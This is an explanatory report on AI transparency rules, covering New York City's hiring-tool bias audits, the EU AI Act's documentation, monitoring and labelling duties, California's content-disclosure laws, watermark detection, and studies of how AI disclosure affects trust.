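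For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one. The team found 116 audits, 53% of which included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This percentage isn't directly comparable to the nine ratios in 386 because it counts audits, each of which can contain dozens of ratios.

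Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme results that the missing data allowed. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants are missing the information, the group's true selection rate lies between

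*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 39 of 150 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.26 / 0.30 = 0.87. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 39 / 200 = 19.5% and their ratio 0.65. If the tool instead advanced all 50, the women's rate would be 89 / 200 = 44.5%. That would be the highest rate, so the men's ratio would be 0.30 / 0.445 = 0.67. Either sex could therefore be at a serious disadvantage even though the published ratio is 0.87.

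In this worst case, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could fall below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed among groups in the same way as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

An audit may also contain little or no data about the employer that publishes it. The rules let auditors pool data from several companies that use the same tool, even if those companies set different cut-offs. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. One audit used randomly generated scores, which tend to look fair whatever the real tool does.

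Comparing scores with the median can also hide a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 48 / 52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 14 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 6 / 14 = 0.43. The employer can comply with the law by publishing the first ratio.

Readers also struggle to connect an audit to the software now in use. The law requires employers to state when they first used a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date in 86% of the audits. Without a version number, they often could not tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next. A published commitment of the kind Kroll and colleagues proposed would have let an auditor check for such changes.

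### A regulator that waited for complaints

A regulator that demanded records from employers could have found some of these problems. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, concluded in December 2025 that the agency could look for violations itself but rarely did. Timko and Schmidt describe the Comptroller's findings in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits under the law.

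DCWP relied on complaints, and it received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by calling to complain about hiring software. Three quarters of their calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even if every call had reached DCWP, it might have received few complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

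DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditors' independence, the data used and how the results were posted. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the agency took the companies from those lists. Its review therefore missed employers that had posted nothing, including any that had hidden a bad result.

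The agency lacked the expertise and money for this work. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had made little use of it.

DCWP told the Comptroller in its reply that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because null compliance makes such evidence hard to find without an investigation. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer complaint procedures, more expert help and closer review of the audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying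 on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, had promised to double the agency's funding, as Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani Appoints Pro Labor Lawyer to Run Worker Protection Agency* (2025) reported. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published in April, describes early action on hotel fees, couriers' pay and employment agencies, but none on bias audits. By November, the agency had more staff and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. The City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such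 tools affect employees.

Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law but left out its audit requirement. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants the name and purpose of a hiring tool, the personal data it analyses and where the data came from, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). They don't have to test the tool for bias, but courts may consider evidence of testing in discrimination cases. Employers therefore have a reason to test, since good results may help their defence, but they don't have to publish bad results.

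## The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the companies that develop AI systems, unlike New York's law on hiring software. The provider of a high-risk system must document it, ensure that it keeps logs, write instructions for deployers and report serious incidents. Deployers and authorities receive most of this information, while the people affected by the system receive little. These duties do not seem to have taken practical effect yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules they depend on until at least December 2027.

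An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product safety laws that apply to it. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists sensitive uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. Annex I lists the product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

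Suppose a company develops a tool that marks essays from 0 to 100 and sells it to a public exam board. The board receives 50,000 essays from its annual vocational exam. Its examiners see the tool's marks and can change them. The company is the provider, the board is the deployer and the candidates are affected people.

### The file, the logs and the instructions

Under Article 11, the company must write technical documentation before it sells the tool. The documentation covers the tool's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin of the training data, and the test results, with dated and signed reports. The company must keep the documentation current and be ready to show it to national authorities for ten years. The Act gives the exam board no general right to see it, and candidates and journalists have no right to see it. Small companies may use a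 simplified form, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

The tool must also record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The article lists specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. The company that sells the exam tool has more freedom over what to log, but a useful log would contain the tool's version number, the length and format of each essay, the mark, and any change an examiner made.

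The company and the board each keep the logs they control, and authorities can request them, but candidates do not receive them. They must keep the logs for at least six months, which is too short for a yearly exam because the board could delete one year's logs before the next year's essays arrive. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so the board should probably keep its logs longer.

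The exam board learns about the tool mainly from its instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate or threaten people's rights. They must also describe planned changes, maintenance, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to read the logs. The Act requires some of the most useful information only in some cases. The company must report performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and describe the tool's ability to help explain its output "where applicable". A tool that cannot explain a mark may therefore comply, as long as the board can still interpret the marks and use them properly.

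Article 14 requires the company to design the tool so that examiners can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its marks. Examiners must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The board must choose examiners with the necessary training and authority. The apartment-pricing experiments suggest that good instructions alone won't be enough for examiners to notice the tool's mistakes.

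Candidates receive a notice that the board uses the tool, and some may be able to demand an explanation under Article 86.

### Self-assessment and the public database

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The exam company carries out its own assessment, checking its quality management, documentation and development process. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to review the documentation before the tool goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

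The rules are different for software that hospitals use to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Medical triage is also on the Annex III list, but triage software may be a medical device too. If it is both, the provider must follow the procedure for medical devices, as the European Union clarified in 2026. If the medical device rules require a notified body, that body examines the software's file in confidence.

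The exam company must also enter its tool in an EU database before selling it. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The exam board, as a public authority, must register its own use of the tool and summarise its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Anyone can read these entries, except those on policing, migration and asylum, which go into a closed section. A candidate could therefore learn how accurate the company says the tool is, but could not check the figure, because the database does not contain the test reports or the logs.

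A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use appears in Annex III. This exemption covers narrow or preparatory tasks that do not pose a significant risk. One example in the Act's preamble is software that checks whether a teacher's completed marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern. The provider must still register such a system, but since the 2026 amendments the entry no longer includes a summary of why the provider considers the system exempt or a list of the countries where it is available. Authorities can request the full assessment. The public can see which exemption the provider relies on but not the reasoning, which an outsider would need to challenge the provider's decision.

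### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance after the sale and throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. The company must explain how it will do this in a monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so it is available to authorities but not to the public. The original wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

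Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. They must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. The article does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the person harmed.

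### From records to assurance

The exam board will rely on the tool for essays that nobody has written yet, while the test results concern essays from the past. To get from one to the other, the company has to assume that the new essays will resemble the old ones. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other fields write such reasoning down as an assurance case, which sets out each claim with its evidence and assumptions. A good one also states what would make the claim doubtful. The AI Act does not call for an assurance case by name, but the technical documentation should contain most of the parts, and the monitoring plan can specify when to reopen a claim. For the exam tool, part of the case might look like this:

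| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Event that should reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's mark is within five points of an examiner's on at least 90% of essays | 1,840 of 2,000 test essays (92%) | Future essays resemble the test essays | A new exam format, or a rate below 87% in a yearly check |
| Examiners catch seriously wrong marks | They corrected 85 of 100 planted errors in a trial | They have as much time per essay as in the trial | The board cuts the time per essay |
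| The tool in use is the one the company tested | The logs and test reports have the same version number | Every change to the tool changes the version number | An unknown version appears in the logs |

The last column matters most when people at one organisation hold the evidence and people at another notice the event. The exam board knows when it cuts examiners' time, but only the company may know that the trial depended on that time. Unless the instructions mention this, nobody at the board has a reason to report the cut.

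### An example of drift

Performance drift means that a system becomes less accurate after release, often because the cases it receives have changed. Suppose the company starts selling its tool in January 2028. After each exam, the board has examiners mark 400 randomly chosen essays without seeing the tool's marks. If the true rate of agreement within five points is 90%, the standard deviation of the rate in such a sample is

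√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The monitoring plan therefore calls for a reassessment if the rate falls below 87%, two standard deviations under the promised 90%.

In 2028 the tool agrees with the examiners on 366 of the 400 essays, or 91.5%. In 2029 it agrees on 359, or 89.75%. This is slightly less than the company promised, but chance could easily explain the shortfall. In 2030 it agrees on only 338, or 84.5%, and the board reports this to the company.

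The logs help the company find the reason. In 2030 the board let half the candidates type their essays, and the average length rose from 450 words to 540. The company had tested the tool only on handwritten essays. In the 2030 sample, the tool agreed with examiners on 182 of 200 handwritten essays (91%) but on only 156 of 200 typed ones (78%). It still worked as well as before on handwritten essays, but the assumption that future essays would be similar to those tested no longer held.

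The board could have noticed the change in length as soon as it uploaded the essays, before any examiner had marked one. But that alone would not prove that the marks were worse, since the tool might have handled longer essays well. The board needed the examiners' independent marks to find out. The share of marks that examiners change in ordinary use would be a poor substitute, because a steady 4% a year would look reassuring even if examiners had accepted more of the tool's mistakes in 2030.

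An overall rate can also hide a failure that affects a small group. Suppose that only 10% of candidates had typed their essays, all because of a disability. The expected rate of agreement would then be

0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 78% = 89.7%,

which would not trigger a reassessment. The board would need a separate check on typed essays, with more of them than the 40 or so that a random sample of 400 would contain. With only 40, the standard deviation is almost five percentage points. If the tool's errors amounted to unlawful discrimination against these candidates, the company would also have a serious incident to report.

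The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters its purpose. Drift alone does not require one, and in this example the essays changed while the tool stayed the same. But the company must take corrective action once it has reason to think the tool no longer meets the requirements. It could tell the board to stop using the tool on typed essays, or it could retrain the tool. Retraining might count as a substantial modification, in which case the company would have to assess the tool again before selling the new version.

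### Testing whether instructions work

Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent", a standard that an auditor cannot measure directly. Engineers have started to break the article into parts. An online guide for developers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, matches engineering practices to individual points of the article. For example, it links explainability techniques to the points on explaining output, interpreting it and supporting human oversight.

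Developers can use such a list to see where a technique might help, but using the technique does not prove that the deployer understands the result. The question lists that Brännström and colleagues wrote for a municipality's recruitment tool are closer to a test, but they do not measure understanding either.

An assessor of the exam tool could check the same requirement more or less thoroughly. Software can confirm that the instructions contain an accuracy figure. To find out whether the figure is right, the assessor can run the tool again on the 2,000 test essays and count the matches. To find out whether examiners can use the information, the assessor has to run a trial with them. For example, if the instructions warn that marks are unreliable for essays longer than 600 words, the assessor could give 20 examiners the instructions and ten marked essays, three of them over that length, and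 count how many examiners question those three marks. The Act sets no pass mark for any of these tests, so companies are waiting for technical standards to make the requirement more precise.

### What applies now

Companies that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are legally presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards are late. Denmark's standards organisation reported in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, published after the final vote, that work on the standards was continuing. The amendments also require the Commission to request further standards that would let manufacturers meet the AI Act and the product safety laws together.

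Articles 11 to 14 were due to apply to systems like the exam tool from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. The articles on conformity assessment, registration, monitoring and incident reports were not postponed, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But like Article 86, they depend on the postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk. The most natural reading is therefore that they do not yet apply to any system, although the amending law does not state this.

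A company that sells the first copy of a system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a tool sold only to private schools has no such deadline. This exception gives the provider of an old tool a reason to leave drift uncorrected, because fixing it through a redesign could make the tool subject to the Act.

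The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly provided more time, though other critics think the Act requires too little.

### Disclosure or the provider's own account

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) concluded that the Commission's original proposal replaced transparency with communication. They use "transparency" to mean that outsiders can see the original material, such as code, training data or the minutes of a meeting. "Communication" means that the organisation under scrutiny describes that material in its own words and decides what to leave out. They compare AI providers to the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw information and argued that transparency required it to structure and explain information for the public.

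Busuioc and her co-authors argued that, under the proposal, a provider could satisfy Article 13 with performance statistics and directions for use while revealing little about how the system worked. The provider would also usually assess its own compliance. Authorities could see more but had to keep it confidential, and affected people had no way to complain to them. Busuioc and her co-authors call journalists, researchers and complainants "fire alarms" because these groups alert authorities to problems that providers have not reported. Without them, authorities would mostly examine what providers pointed out.

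Parliament and the member states changed several of these points before adopting the Act.

| Criticism of the proposal | The Act today |
|---|---|
| Affected people cannot complain to the authorities | Article 85 lets anyone complain |
| Only providers have to register | Public authorities must also register their use of most Annex III systems |
| Deployers owe affected people almost no information | Deployers must tell people that they use a system from Annex III to make decisions about them, and some people can demand an explanation |
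| Providers decide for themselves whether they are transparent enough | Still true of most Annex III uses |
| Authorities must keep what they learn confidential | Still true, and they can demand source code only after other checks have failed or proved insufficient |

The final Act therefore addresses the objection about complaints better than the objection about secrecy, because the exam company still writes nearly everything that the board and the public read about its tool.

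Confidential access can nevertheless reveal more than publication would. An authority can obtain the exam tool's documentation and training data, and its source code if necessary. The company could not publish all of this, because the training data include candidates' essays. An authority could discover the 78% agreement rate by running typed essays through the tool, but a candidate who read the published instructions would see only the company's 92%. New York's published audits gave outsiders far less information.

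Busuioc and colleagues acknowledge that authorities have these powers, but doubt that understaffed offices will use them without a specific reason to suspect a system. New York's experience supports their doubt, since the agency that waited for complaints about hiring software received hardly any. The right to complain under Article 85 may not help much either, because a candidate who knows only her own mark cannot tell that the tool does worse on typed essays in general.

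Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights could investigate such a pattern. Since the 2026 amendments, they request a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority, the national office that enforces the Act. That office must obtain the documentation from the provider or deployer if necessary. Confidential material can therefore reach more than one public body, but not the press. The exam board could publish its yearly agreement rates for typed and handwritten essays without exposing the company's code or any candidate's essay, but the Act does not require this.

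## Labels on AI-generated content and notices that one is talking to a machine

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but a simpler set of duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies must now tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at something an AI system has made. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect on the same day. Anyone can understand these disclosures, unlike a credit formula or an impact ratio, but it is less clear what people should conclude from them.

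### What Article 50 requires

The duties in the table come from the current text of the AI Act's *Article 50*, published by the European Commission. All of them also have exceptions for law enforcement.

| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | It is obvious |
| Mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Standard editing, or changes that do not substantially alter the original |
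| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | None |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet disclosure |
| Label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Suppose a cosmetics company uses an AI video generator to show a famous actor praising its face cream. The generator's provider must mark the file in a way that software can read, and the cosmetics company must add a label that viewers notice without special tools. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a deepfake as content that closely resembles a person, object, place or event that exists or plausibly could, and that would falsely appear authentic. The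 actor's endorsement meets this definition, but a talking cat in the same advertisement generally would not.

A fan who makes a similar video for fun and posts it online does not have to label it, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The website that shows it has no duty under Article 50 either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not classify platforms that only distribute other people's content as deployers, and merely encourage them to preserve marks. Professional fraudsters must label their deepfakes, but they have a strong incentive not to.

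The exception for text lets a newspaper publish an AI-written article about an election without a label if an editor has checked its substance, not just its spelling. Readers don't learn that AI wrote the article, but they know which publisher to hold responsible for its mistakes.

The rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, also help people find out who is responsible. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent that phones a hotel must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is calling. Describing the agent as an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms of service is not sufficient, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). California's SB 243 separately requires operators of "companion chatbots" to notify users, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025).

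Providers whose systems were on the EU market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The other duties had no grace period. National authorities enforce most of Article 50 and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Poland's enforcement office opened on 28 October and was the first in the EU to be fully set up, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026).

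### Why California dropped the visible label

SB 942 originally applied to companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users. Its disclosure and detection requirements covered images, video and audio, but not text. Companies had to embed a hidden disclosure in this content giving the provider's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They also had to offer a free tool for detecting their own systems' output and give users the option of adding a visible label.

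On 30 September 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, California rewrote it through SB 1000, so providers no longer have to offer the visible label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both laws, said in a statement quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise welcomed the bill, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from.

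Becker also wanted hidden disclosures that other companies' software could read. A 2025 amendment requires large online platforms to read data about a file's origin, but only if the data follow widely adopted standards. SB 942 had not required generators to follow those standards, so a platform could have ignored a disclosure that complied with SB 942. SB 1000 closes this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the bill also extends the law to smaller providers, replaces the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool", and exempts minor changes such as cropping. A company can meet the tool requirement by using a suitable third-party product.

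People who cannot speak because of conditions such as ALS may use an AI voice to say their own words. Disability Rights California warned that a mark on the recording could make their speech look fake and reveal their disability. The enacted law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029, when they will have to carry a hidden disclosure that identifies them as such.

### Signed metadata, watermarks and detectors

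Metadata are information stored in a file alongside its content. To sign them, an image generator writes a record of where the image came from and calculates a short fingerprint of the image. It then uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for both. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from the provider and that nobody has changed the image since. Signed metadata are hard to forge, but a screenshot copies the picture without them, and some software discards them when it converts a file.

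A watermark is embedded in the content itself, as small changes to the pixels of an image or a slight bias in the choice of words in a text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that screenshots, file compression and editing software can remove watermarks relatively easily. People can also put a false watermark on a genuine photograph by feeding it into a generator that returns it otherwise unchanged. A politician photographed taking a bribe could use this trick to make the photograph look AI-generated.

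The difficulty with text is easiest to see in a simplified example. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a provider secretly divides all tokens into two groups, A and B, that people use equally often, and biases its model so that 65% of its tokens come from group A. If each token is an independent draw, the probability that a passage of *n* tokens contains at least *k* from group A is

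P = Σ [ *n*! / (*i*! (*n* − *i*)!) ] × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where *p* is 0.65 for the model and 0.5 for a person. If the detector flags any 200-token passage with at least 120 tokens from group A, it catches about 94% of the model's passages and wrongly flags about 0.3% of human ones. A university that checks 10,000 human essays of this length would still wrongly suspect about 30 students.

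If a student replaces half of the model's tokens with her own, the expected share of tokens from group A falls to 57.5%, and the detector catches only about 26% of such passages. It does about as poorly on a 50-token passage, where it must require 35 tokens from group A to keep false alarms near 0.3% and then catches about 28% of the model's passages. The provider could strengthen the bias toward group A, but this would interfere more with the model's choice of words.

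Anthropic has announced a text watermark for future Claude models. It says the watermark has no practical effect on quality and cannot be traced to a person or a chat. Critics replied that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, answered that quality suffers only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

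Detectors that look for a provider's mark can confirm its presence, but a negative result proves little. The content may come from a person, from another company's model, or from the same model after someone removed the mark. Forensic detectors look instead for statistical traces that AI systems leave unintentionally. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice does not yet class them as reliable enough.

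Because no single technique meets all the requirements of Article 50, companies that sign the voluntary code must generally combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. They must also offer detectors, usually for free, and make watermark detection work across companies by 2 February 2027. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No common benchmarks exist for testing the marks, so providers initially have to assess their own.

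Independent tests from 2025, before the laws applied, were discouraging. Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image-generating systems and found adequate marking in only a minority. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner built a tool called UnMarker that removes image watermarks without knowing how they work. It cut the best detection rate for the watermarks hardest to remove to 43%. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. These tests concern different stages, and a mark must survive all of them to benefit a viewer. They cannot show how well companies have complied since August 2026.

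### Trust in people who disclose

Many universities and employers also ask people to disclose when they have used AI in their work. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested how others respond to such disclosure in *The transparency dilemma*, which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In one, students judged a professor who said that AI had helped with grading, said that a human teaching assistant had helped, or mentioned no help. Students had the least trust in the professor who disclosed using AI.

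The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that disclosure lowered trust by 16% in the grading case, by 18% when companies disclosed using AI in advertisements, and by 20% when graphic designers disclosed it to clients. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and changing the wording did not prevent this. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. People were trusted even less when someone else exposed their AI use.

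Glessmer (2025), summarizing the research, notes that participants also trusted an AI system working on its own more than a person who disclosed using AI, so a general dislike of machines cannot fully explain the loss of trust. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical. This made the person seem less committed and less authentic, which lowered trust.

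These experiments tested reactions to people who use AI in their own work, so they are better evidence about the rules of universities and employers than about Article 50. A client may wonder whether a designer made an effort, while a viewer of the face-cream advertisement wants to know whether the actor really said those words. Many professional texts are also exempt from the duty to label, either because they do not inform the public about matters of public interest or because an editor has reviewed them.

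The effect of disclosing AI use can also depend on context. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb host profiles written by humans. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Labelling laws make people more aware of such mixtures.

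*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how 40 news readers responded to articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed disclosure. Readers checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure. About two thirds of the participants preferred the detailed version even though it lowered their trust. The results are tentative because the sample was small.

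### Labels and belief in true and false claims

Labels also affect how accurate people think a text is. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) randomly divided a representative sample of British adults into two groups and gave both the same article, with an AI label for only one group. The label made people rate the article as less accurate, but it had few wider effects.

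Labels may be less effective at reducing persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-generated arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. This result gives reason to doubt that labels will protect voters from automated propaganda, though it is reasonable to be persuaded by a good argument regardless of who wrote it.

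Testing whether labels improve judgement requires showing people both true and false claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, showing them posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. The labels were correct, wrong or missing. According to the summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

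The increased belief in unlabelled falsehoods resembles the "implied truth effect", which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated in 2020 with warnings on false news headlines. When no headlines had warnings, participants were willing to share 29.8% of the false ones. When some had warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for false headlines with a warning but rose to 36.2% for false headlines without one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

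A warning that a headline is false is a stronger statement than a label saying that AI made an image, so Pennycook's percentages do not carry over to AI labels. But the image experiment found the same kind of effect with AI labels, which supports Becker's objection to them. Pennycook and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they labeled true headlines "verified", since people no longer took a missing warning as a sign of truth. Under California's plan, cameras are similarly to record that their photographs are genuine. But a genuine photograph can illustrate a false claim, so a label that only confirms its origin could also mislead people.

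### Whether lower trust is a mistake

People can be right to trust a post less when it is labelled as AI-generated. If 60 of every 100 labelled posts are false, compared with 20 of every 100 unlabelled ones, people should trust labelled posts less. If the two rates are the same, the label is no evidence of whether a post is true, and trusting labelled posts less is a mistake. As honest publishers use more AI illustrations, a label becomes a weaker sign that a claim is false.

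Most of the experiments measure trust without establishing how much trust the content or the person deserved. A better measure is the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. Suppose people rate their belief from 0 to 100, and without labels they give true claims an average of 70 and false claims 50. If labels lower the ratings to 65 and 35, the gap grows from 20 to 30 points, and people have become better at telling truth from falsehood. If labels lower them to 55 and 35, the gap is still 20, and people have only become more suspicious. Measuring only the fall in trust would make labelling look harmful in both cases. Experiments should also include unlabelled posts, since labelling some posts can make people worse at judging the rest.

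The same approach would help with the professor. Researchers could have her grade a set of essays with AI and a similar set without it, compare both sets of marks with those of an independent panel, and tell students the results. If AI made the marks less accurate and students' trust fell accordingly, their loss of trust would be informed. If the marks were equally accurate and students still trusted her less, doubts about accuracy could not be the reason. Students might still have a fair complaint, because they expected their professor to read their work. People also trusted an AI alone more than a person using AI, which may be rational. In the pooled experiments on people working with AI, the combination often did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task.

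Even an informed penalty could teach people to hide their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann warn that it may encourage concealment and fall mainly on those who follow the rules. If disclosure costs a person *d* in trust, exposure by someone else costs *e*, and the probability of exposure is *q*, then hiding the use of AI costs less on average whenever

*q* × *e* < *d*.

If disclosing AI use lowers trust by 16 points and being exposed lowers it by 24, hiding it preserves more trust on average as long as the probability of exposure is below two thirds. Reliable watermarks would raise that probability and give people more reason to disclose. But the detector in the earlier example is unlikely to catch a student who rewrites half of her essay. None of the 13 experiments measured whether people stopped disclosing after others trusted them less for it.

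An employer that kept its own logs of AI use could test whether the penalty for disclosing that use leads staff to hide it or to use AI less. It could ask all staff to declare when they used AI, but show the declarations only to the clients of a randomly chosen half. If staff whose clients saw the declarations later declared a smaller share of their logged use, the penalty would be leading them to hide it. If they used less AI and declared it as fully as before, they would be changing how they work. Repeating the test a year later would show whether the penalty fades as AI becomes more common, which the University of Arizona lists as an open question.

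## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and disclosure of training data

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much developers publish about their foundation models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that companies can adapt for many products. Training data is one of the topics on which companies score lowest. California and the EU now require developers to publish summaries of the data they use for training.

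### How the Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company's score is the number of indicators on which the researchers judge its disclosures sufficient. The 34 upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 are downstream indicators, which cover who uses the model, under what rules and with what effects.

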